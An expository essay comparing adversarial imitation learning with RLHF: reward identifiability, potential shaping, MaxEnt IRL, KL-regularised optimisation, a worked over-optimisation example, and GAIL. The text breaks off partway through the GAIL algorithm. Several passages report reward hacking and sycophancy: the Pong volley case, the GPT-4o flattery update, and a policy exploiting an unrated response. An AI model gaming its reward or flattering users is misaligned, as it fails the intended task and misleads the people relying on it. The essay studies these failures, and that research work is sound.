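# What adversarial imitation learning teaches about the exploitation of learned reward models

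## Background: learning a reward and then optimizing it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. For many tasks nobody can write down how to calculate that score, so developers fit a function to human examples or judgements and use its output as the reward. Training can then produce behaviour that the function scores highly but nobody wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes such a case in the video game Pong. When the researchers gathered all the human judgements at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same events.

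Researchers in two fields have faced this problem. Imitation learning trains a system from examples of expert behaviour, and since 2016 much of the work has used a reward from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the system's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to human judgements, and it helped turn language models into chat assistants. Did imitation learning researchers, over a decade of work, foresee what happens when developers train language models on learned rewards?

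### States, actions and returns

Both traditions describe a task as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, and the dynamics determine which state follows. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The return is the sum of those numbers over a whole run, usually with later ones discounted. The system being trained is described as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return.

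Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in these terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, which is rarely true in robotics. The reward is missing, however, because a summary comes with no score comparable to a win or loss in a game. Work on RLHF often simplifies further by treating the prompt as the only state and the complete response as a single action.

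People can supply the missing information in two forms. A demonstration records the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took while doing the task. A comparison is a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another. Comparisons are most useful when people can recognize good behaviour but cannot produce it. Few people could control a simulated one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but Christiano and colleagues trained such a robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

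### From copying an expert to asking for comparisons

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them through behaviour cloning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) defines as supervised prediction of the expert's action in a given state. Language models learn this way during pretraining, and again when developers fine-tune them on example answers. Mistakes can compound, because one wrong action can put the policy in a state the expert never visited, where the demonstrations give no guidance. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that allows a mistake at every step. Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act,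 asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer what an expert is trying to achieve. The learner looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores highest, then trains a policy on that reward. The reward might still give guidance in situations the demonstrations do not cover, but many different rewards explain the same demonstrations. In adversarial versions of IRL, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy learns to act in ways the discriminator labels as the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) uses the discriminator's output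 only as a temporary reward, while adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2017) is designed to extract a reward that others can reuse.

RLHF learns its reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had fitted the reward model and optimized against it at the same time, collecting new comparisons throughout. Developers of language models have more often done the steps in sequence and frozen the reward model before the last one. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning on problems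 whose answers a program can check. Sun and van der Schaar class RLHF as a form of IRL because it also infers an objective from human data. If they are right, RLHF researchers should be able to learn something from the older literature.

### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to a policy

A reward model has to turn comparisons into numbers, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r for the reward. The model sets

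P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which trains it to assign high probability to the choices people actually made. Because the formula uses only differences, the absolute level of the scores has no meaning.

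The next step is to train the policy on r, and maximizing r alone tends to go badly. Language models trained without any restraint often end up producing nonsensical text, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it stood before this step. The policy π maximizes

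E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over those responses of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The best possible policy has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use to train on comparisons without a separate reward model:

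π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, let π* denote the right-hand side. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π*.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference almost regardless of the rewards, while a small β puts nearly all the probability on the responses with the highest scores. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the reward model scores the second answer 2 points higher. The second answer's probability rises to about 7% with β = 1 and to more than 99% with β = 0.2.

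The arithmetic is the same whether or not the rival deserves its 2 points. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part q and a spurious part s, so that r = αq + (1 − α)s. Both parts are in the same exponential, so a lower β amplifies both. In a small example from the paper, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate of the answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. The penalty does not distinguish real improvements from errors. Its usefulness as a safeguard depends on an assumption, which Rafailov and colleagues make explicit, that the reward model is accurate close to the reference policy and less accurate far from it.

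### Reward hacking and over-optimization

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward while failing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward (a stand-in for the true one) unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. When all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant.

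So practically every learned reward is hackable in principle, which makes the definition a poor guide to any particular training run. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a reward is hackable doesn't tell us whether the policy that training actually produces does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimization breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In RLHF the natural base policy is the reference model.

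Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. To detect it, experimenters need a second score they trust, called a gold reward, which may come from people or from a larger reward model standing in for them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats over-optimization, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. This grouping is convenient for a survey, but the failures have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

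### Where the reward goes wrong

A learned reward can be wrong even on behaviour that the data cover well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company thought they had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. More ratings of the same kind would have done little to help. Paid raters can miss errors too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

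The Pong failure, by contrast, came from missing data. A program with access to the game's true score answered the comparisons, so the labels were sound, but they covered only early play, and the learned reward was wrong where it had no data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the same process in language models. Developers fit the reward model to pairs of responses from the starting model, but as training changes the policy, its responses stop resembling those pairs. If the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses do not fix this, because the best fit to those responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) links the resulting mistake to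 what older work on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets called extrapolation error. In behaviour cloning the policy also moves away from its data, but it does so by accident, whereas optimizing a learned reward favours responses that the reward model overrates.

A policy can also fail in a new setting even if the reward was right on everything it did in training. If the prize in a game always lies at the right-hand edge during training, "reach the prize" and "go right" earn the same reward, and nothing in training determines which the policy learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this problem from a badly specified reward, since it can occur when the reward is perfect, and connects it to the old difficulty in IRL that several rewards explain the same behaviour. Similarly, a learned reward may fit every comparison and still mislead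 once the dynamics change or someone trains a new policy on it.

Real cases can mix these causes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit, that reward tended to favour answers containing the creatures over other answers to the same problem. That is an error on behaviour in plain view. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, however, and the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it, so the habit had also generalized to a setting where nothing rewarded it directly. (The company did not specify whether a trained reward model produced the signal.)

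### What would count as a prediction

In hindsight, Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, fits every case above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, rightly calls it a useful warning rather than a theorem about every reward model. The law is so general that it fits almost any outcome, so it hardly counts as a prediction of these cases.

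A finding from imitation learning counts as a successful prediction only if researchers stated it before the corresponding result on language models, or independently of it, and if it specifies when reward hacking occurs and what reduces it. One candidate is the claim that a learned reward becomes unreliable if developers freeze it while the policy keeps changing, but stays reliable if they retrain it on the policy's latest behaviour. Whether or not this claim is true, it has the right form because it gives a condition and a remedy, and an experiment on a language model could contradict it.

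The two traditions' independence is hard to establish because ideas passed between them. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher reward, because they expected these methods to tolerate a changing reward, and they cited GAIL as a precedent. A lesson borrowed this way still counts as one from imitation learning if the imitation result came first.

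The settings also differ enough that a sound finding about imitation may not hold for language models. Imitation researchers have mostly worked with simulated bodies that act over many steps, where the learner has to discover the dynamics by acting. A language model is already competent when RLHF begins, is penalized for moving away from its reference policy, and typically receives one score for a whole response. The discriminator in adversarial imitation also keeps learning as the policy does, while the reward model in RLHF usually stays fixed. A finding that depends on the reward changing during training therefore applies directly to RLHF only where developers keep retraining the reward model.

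## From 1999: why demonstrations and comparisons leave the reward undetermined

A learned reward can be wrong even when the data behind it are accurate and unlimited, because several reward functions may fit the same data equally well. This is called reward ambiguity, or partial identifiability. It does harm only if those reward functions lead to different behaviour, so the questions are how much ambiguity a given kind of data leaves and whether it can make training go wrong. The first precise answer came from a paper on how to add bonuses to a reward so that a system learns faster.

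### Potential shaping

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a few states in a row. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. The agent can repeat these two steps forever and keep gaining reward without reaching the goal.

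Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that R and R′ have the same optimal policies, whatever the dynamics. In the bicycle example, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal pays 3 for a step forward and takes 3 away for a step back. The round trip again costs 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

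The proof takes a few lines. Over n steps the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect s₀, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which ones are best.

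Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change can make a bad policy optimal under some dynamics, so it isn't safe when the dynamics are unknown. The large family of harmless bonuses is useful to a designer, but it limits what anyone can infer about a reward from behaviour. If two rewards always produce the same optimal behaviour, watching that behaviour cannot tell them apart.

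### Which policy, and which reward

A year later, Ng and Russell studied how to infer a reward from behavior in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found far more ambiguity than shaping alone creates. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A reward of 1 for doing what the expert does and 0 for anything else also fits perfectly, but it doesn't show what the expert was trying to achieve. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but that reward is not guaranteed to be the expert's own.

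Plain imitation may not require the true reward. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, a policy that matches the expert's average feature counts earns as much as the expert whatever the weights are. But many different policies match the same counts. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random policy that matches them. When the dynamics are deterministic, this gives each path a probability proportional to exp(reward of the path). Three equally good routes between two places get a third each, even if two of them share their first road. A model that randomizes evenly at each junction would give those two only a quarter each.

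Ziebart and colleagues fitted the method to GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested it on held-out trips. In 53% of these trips, the predicted route matched the driver's over at least 90% of the distance, compared with 47% for an earlier margin-based method.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, points out that maximum entropy determines which policy to infer from the demonstrations but not which reward. Without discounting, the shaping terms telescope, so they add the same amount to the total reward of every path between the same two states. That multiplies each path's exp(reward) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

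### What one expert reveals, and what two reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the remaining freedom exactly. Their expert maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of its own choices, so it takes better actions more often and never rules any action out. Suppose an observer knows this expert's policy π perfectly, along with the dynamics, γ and λ. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, one and only one reward produces π with v as the expert's expected future earnings:

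f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The observer may pick v freely. An expert may favour an action for its immediate reward or because it leads to better states, and the policy reflects only the two combined. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, leaving 16 free, one per state. The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so every reward that fits the policy is the logarithm of the policy plus some shaping.

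Setting v to zero leaves only λ log π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy as the simplest representative of the class. The log-policy fits the expert's behavior as well as the true reward does, though it only describes that behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the equivalent theorem for models of how people make choices over time.

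Economists also had a reason to care. Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that a pattern fitted to people's past decisions will fail once a new policy changes their circumstances, because their decisions will change too. Cao and colleagues cite this argument to explain why an observer might want the actual reward and not just any reward that fits. Their second theorem shows that observing two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics usually determines the reward up to a constant. A patient expert and an impatient one value the future differently, so comparing them separates an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to.

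*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive condition for when two environments fail to identify the reward. They fail if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same function. Even if the reward is identifiable in theory, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when the environments are nearly alike. Some environments are also more informative than others. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), unlimited feedback in one environment yields a reward that works in both, while unlimited feedback in the other still allows rewards that fail when used in the first.

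Text generation has no second environment of this sort, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect. If language models needed the reward behind their training data in the full sense Lucas had in mind, this remedy would be unavailable.

### What each kind of data can and cannot detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) puts demonstrations and comparisons in one framework, treating each data source as a function that takes in the true reward and returns observations. Two rewards that give the same observations are indistinguishable, however much data the learner collects. A source is good enough for a given purpose if indistinguishable rewards always serve that purpose equally well. The table gives the paper's main results for a fixed environment. "Noisy" means that the judge chooses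 according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What the learner observes, without limit | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that leaves the optimal actions the same |
| The policy of a maximum-entropy expert | Potential shaping; shifts of reward among an action's possible next states that keep the average the same |
| The exact return of whole episodes | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards for unreachable steps |
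| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps only |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the scale of the reward, and rewards for impossible steps |

An optimal expert is the least informative source here. Suppose there is a single choice among three actions whose true rewards are 10, 9 and −100. A learned reward of 10, −100 and 9 has the same best action, so observing optimal behaviour cannot rule it out. The error does no harm if the learner finds the best action, but a learner that fails to find it will choose the third action over the second. Skalse and colleagues raise this concern, noting that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to require a reward that ranks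 all policies correctly. Potential shaping preserves that ranking, as the telescoping proof showed.

Noisy comparisons of fragments, by contrast, determine the reward almost completely. This is partly because the theorem artificially lets the judge compare a single step with no step at all, which reveals that step's reward directly. A noisy judge is also more informative than a flawless one, because the learner can work out the margin between two options from how often the judge prefers one to the other. A judge who always picks the better option reveals only their order, which isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, knowing that a great outcome beats a fair one and a fair one beats a poor one doesn't settle whether an even chance of great or poor beats a guaranteed fair outcome. Noise has this advantage only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly, and people's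 errors may not.

With that one exception, every source in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. This guarantee no longer holds when the dynamics change, a problem AIRL was designed to address.

### Choosing a reward when many fit

One way to respond to ambiguity that the data cannot remove is to add assumptions until a single reward is left. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) imposes a normalization that selects one reward from each family related by shaping. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the prior that the true reward is sparse or has low rank. A unique answer is convenient for computation, but it is the true reward only if the assumption holds, and the demonstrations cannot show whether it does.

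The other is to accept the ambiguity and guard against it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, in effect pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as correct. They propose keeping every reward that fits, working out how badly each possible decision could turn out under any of them, and choosing the decision with the least bad worst case. That worst case also measures how uninformative the data are for the purpose at hand.

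In their example, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner must estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct figure is 0.39. The learner receives six demonstrations and comparisons in total, and the rewards consistent with all six give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be off by more than 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be off by 1.64.

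The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback do not even establish which policy Alice prefers. The method can't resolve this uncertainty, but it does reveal it, whereas an arbitrary choice from the set would have concealed it. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates a preference between two policies in a small environment. They do not attempt the much harder problem of searching through every reward that a large neural network could represent.

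### Comparisons of whole responses

RLHF is simpler than any of this when the whole response counts as one action and raters compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x changes no predicted comparison. The optimal policy, π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), does not change either, because the constant multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β).

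This is potential shaping with only one step. The prompt is the starting state, the episode ends with the response, and the potential at the end is zero, so shaping can only add −Φ(x). This term could cause trouble only if a developer compared scores across prompts, for instance by discarding all answers below a fixed score. Such a threshold would be meaningless because comparisons within prompts don't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

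Comparisons that cover every response therefore leave nothing that matters undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition for such coverage in the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. If the arrows lead from every response to every other, directly or through intermediate ones, the data determine all the scores up to one shared constant. If the responses fall into separate groups with no comparisons between groups, each group has its own constant, and the data don't determine how the groups relate.

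Data for language models fall far short of this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and a typical response appears in one comparison or none. The reward model can score the rest because it is a neural network that scores responses by their features, so each comparison also affects the scores of similar responses. Where the training comparisons contain nothing similar, the score is an extrapolation. Theorists therefore have to assume coverage in their proofs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) adapts its coverage condition to RLHF because nobody can observe absolute rewards there.

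### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Raters compare a with b many times, and a wins 73% of the time, so r(a) − r(b) = 1. Set r(b) = 0 and r(a) = 1. Nobody ever compares c with anything, and the network happens to give it a score of 4. The reference policy produces a and b with probability 0.495 each and c with probability 0.01, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r / β) gives

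- a: 0.495 × exp(2) ≈ 3.66
- b: 0.495 × exp(0) ≈ 0.50
- c: 0.01 × exp(8) ≈ 29.8

Dividing by the total, about 34, gives c a probability of 88%, a 11% and b 1%. A response that the reference policy gave once in a hundred times is now the usual answer, though no rater has judged it. If the network had given c a score of 0 instead, a would have a probability of 88% and c about 0.2%. Either network would fit every comparison perfectly. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the probabilities.

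Perhaps c deserves its 4 points, but suppose raters would put it 2 points below b. Under the reference policy, the average learned reward and the average true reward are both about 0.5. Under the trained policy, the average learned reward rises to 3.6 and the average true reward falls to −1.6. The policy has over-optimized the learned reward, even though the labels were accurate and a penalty was in place.

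The KL penalty resists this, and the work on demonstrations shows how. The average reward minus β times the KL divergence equals the average of r + β log π₀, plus β times the policy's entropy. The term β log π₀ is the log-policy reward from the formula of Cao and colleagues, with λ = β, for an expert that behaves like the reference model. RLHF with a KL penalty thus adds a reward learned from comparisons to a reward inferred from demonstrations, with the reference model as the demonstrator. In the example, the reference model produces a 49.5 times as often as c, so the demonstration term favors a by 0.5 × log 49.5, or about 1.95 points. The network scores c 3 points higher than a, so c still has the higher total.

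A larger β would give the demonstrations more weight. With β = 2, c gets only 5%, but a gets only 59%, so the penalty also limits an improvement that the raters endorsed. Comparing c with a or b would be a better remedy. A random pair of responses includes c and a different response about 2% of the time under the reference policy and about 21% of the time under the trained policy, so training on the faulty score has made the fault roughly ten times easier to find, provided that someone is still collecting comparisons.

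### Which ambiguity matters for which method

The constant in r and the score of c are both undetermined, but for different reasons. No number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt would reveal the constant, which training doesn't need. Training does depend heavily on the score of c, but a few comparisons would correct it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both kinds of ambiguity in a single theorem about IRL. With the dynamics and starting distribution fixed, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in places the expert never goes.

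Shaping matters when a method reuses a learned reward under new dynamics, as AIRL aims to, but not for GAIL, which uses its reward only during training. In RLHF on text, the dynamics stay the same throughout, so the ambiguity described by the 1999 theorem doesn't change which policy is optimal. The theorem therefore holds for language models but predicts none of their failures.

Missing coverage matters for both demonstrations and comparisons, but demonstrations offer some protection. If an optimal expert never enters some region, entering it cannot have been the better choice. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward inside such a region is almost unconstrained, but that entering it must still be unattractive enough for the expert to stay out. Comparisons provide no such evidence about a response like c, which the rater never saw. Any protection there has to come from penalizing departures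 from the reference policy, and developers may set that penalty too low.

RLHF also has an ambiguity that can do harm and that unlimited pairwise data would not resolve. If raters choose response a over response b 73% of the time, every rater may mildly prefer a, or 73% of raters may always prefer a and the rest always prefer b. The reward model learns a gap of 1 point in either case, so the policy is trained as if every rater mildly preferred a. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot recover the mix of preferences among raters who differ, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses.

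## 2016: generative adversarial imitation learning and its temporary reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that keeps the trained policy and discards the reward. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and GAIL does not try to identify the right one. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces a wide range of later adversarial methods back to GAIL.

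### Reinforcement learning inside a loop

Most earlier IRL methods worked in a loop. The learner guessed a reward, trained a policy on it, compared that policy with the expert and adjusted the guess, so every adjustment required solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, point out that such methods don't carry over directly to large environments, and that their results can get much worse if the learner solves the inner problems imperfectly. Ho and Ermon raise the more basic question of why an algorithm should recover a reward at all, since researchers often judged IRL algorithms by the behaviour they produced and didn't need the reward afterwards.

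A few months earlier, *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) had avoided the inner loop in another way. It kept the maximum entropy model, in which the expert follows a path with probability exp(reward of the path) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. Nobody can compute that sum for a robot arm, so guided cost learning estimates it from the paths the current policy tries, dividing exp(reward) for each path by the policy's probability of taking it. It then updates the reward, moves the policy a small step towards higher reward, and collects new paths. As the policy improves, it tries more of the high-reward paths, which contribute most to Z.

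Finn and colleagues taught a robot to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. They then moved the rack or cup and trained a policy for the new position, either freezing the learned reward or continuing to update it. Both methods always succeeded with the plate. With the almonds, the frozen reward led to success in 34% of attempts and the updated reward in 84.7%. Finn and colleagues suspected that the demonstrations covered too little of the possible variation, and that attempts in the new position helped the learner distinguish success from failure.

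This early relearning test supports the claim that a learned reward is more reliable if it keeps learning from the policy's latest behaviour. The evidence is thin, though, because the gap appeared on one of two tasks, with two cup positions, and the test changed the conditions as well as freezing the reward. Finn and colleagues concluded that on hard tasks one could keep the policy and discard the reward.

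### From rewards to frequencies

Ho and Ermon began by asking what policy would result from running IRL and then training on the reward it found. They described each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

The expected return of a policy π under any reward r is the weighted sum Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), where the occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is how often π takes action a in state s, discounted by γ. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure is the expert's policy.

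IRL looks for a reward under which the expert does better than any rival. In the maximum entropy version, rivals also get credit for their entropy H(π), the randomness of their choices. A penalty ψ(r) discourages rewards that fit the demonstrations too closely. With ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure, the problem is

max over r, min over π, of Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − H(π) − ψ(r).

The minimum over π is the expensive inner loop, since it requires finding the best rival for each candidate reward. Ho and Ermon prove that reversing the two steps leads to the same policy:

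min over π of { max over r of [Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r)] − H(π) }.

The inner maximum depends only on the gap between the two sets of frequencies and measures its size. So IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's frequencies, and ψ determines how to measure a mismatch. The reward encourages the policy to do more of what it does too rarely. Without a penalty, the reward could grow without limit wherever the frequencies differed, so only an exact match would be acceptable.

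Matching the recorded frequencies exactly is useless in practice, because a few demonstrations include almost none of the states and actions in a large environment, and the policy would have to avoid all the rest. Earlier methods instead allowed only rewards that were weighted sums of chosen features. These methods work in large environments, but they can fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour if the features don't capture what the expert cares about.

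### A penalty that turns the reward into a classifier

GAIL's penalty allows any reward that is positive everywhere. It equals the average of r − log(1 − exp(−r)) over the expert's behaviour, which becomes very large if the expert's own actions earn almost nothing. When this penalty replaces ψ in the inner maximum, the expert's average reward cancels, leaving

E_expert[log(1 − exp(−r))] − E_policy[r].

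Now define D = 1 − exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the expression becomes

E_expert[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)].

This is the usual training objective for a classifier (the logistic loss with its sign reversed), where D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert. Papers differ on whether D is high for the expert or for the learner. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, also make it high for the expert and note that the original GAIL paper does the reverse.

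*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), uses the same objective. In a GAN, one network generates data such as images, while a second learns to distinguish that data from real examples. In GAIL, the policy is the generator and the expert's behaviour provides the real examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. Scale both sets of frequencies so that each adds up to one. A particular state and action then contribute ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to the objective. The slope with respect to D is ρ_E / D − ρ_π / (1 − D), which is zero at

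D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The logit of D*, log(D* / (1 − D*)), is therefore log(ρ_E / ρ_π). A perfect discriminator measures how many times as often the expert does something as the policy does.

Putting D* back into the objective gives 2 · JS(ρ_E, ρ_π) − log 4. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal and never exceeds log 2. GAIL thus minimizes the policy's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert, with an optional entropy bonus. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) places GAIL in the same family as behaviour cloning, which minimizes a KL divergence, and DAgger, which minimizes total variation, another measure of the distance between distributions.

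### The algorithm and its results

Each round of GAIL has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that D rises on the expert's behaviour and falls on the policy's.
3. Score the recorded behaviour with −log(1 − D) and adjust the policy slightly towards a higher total score.

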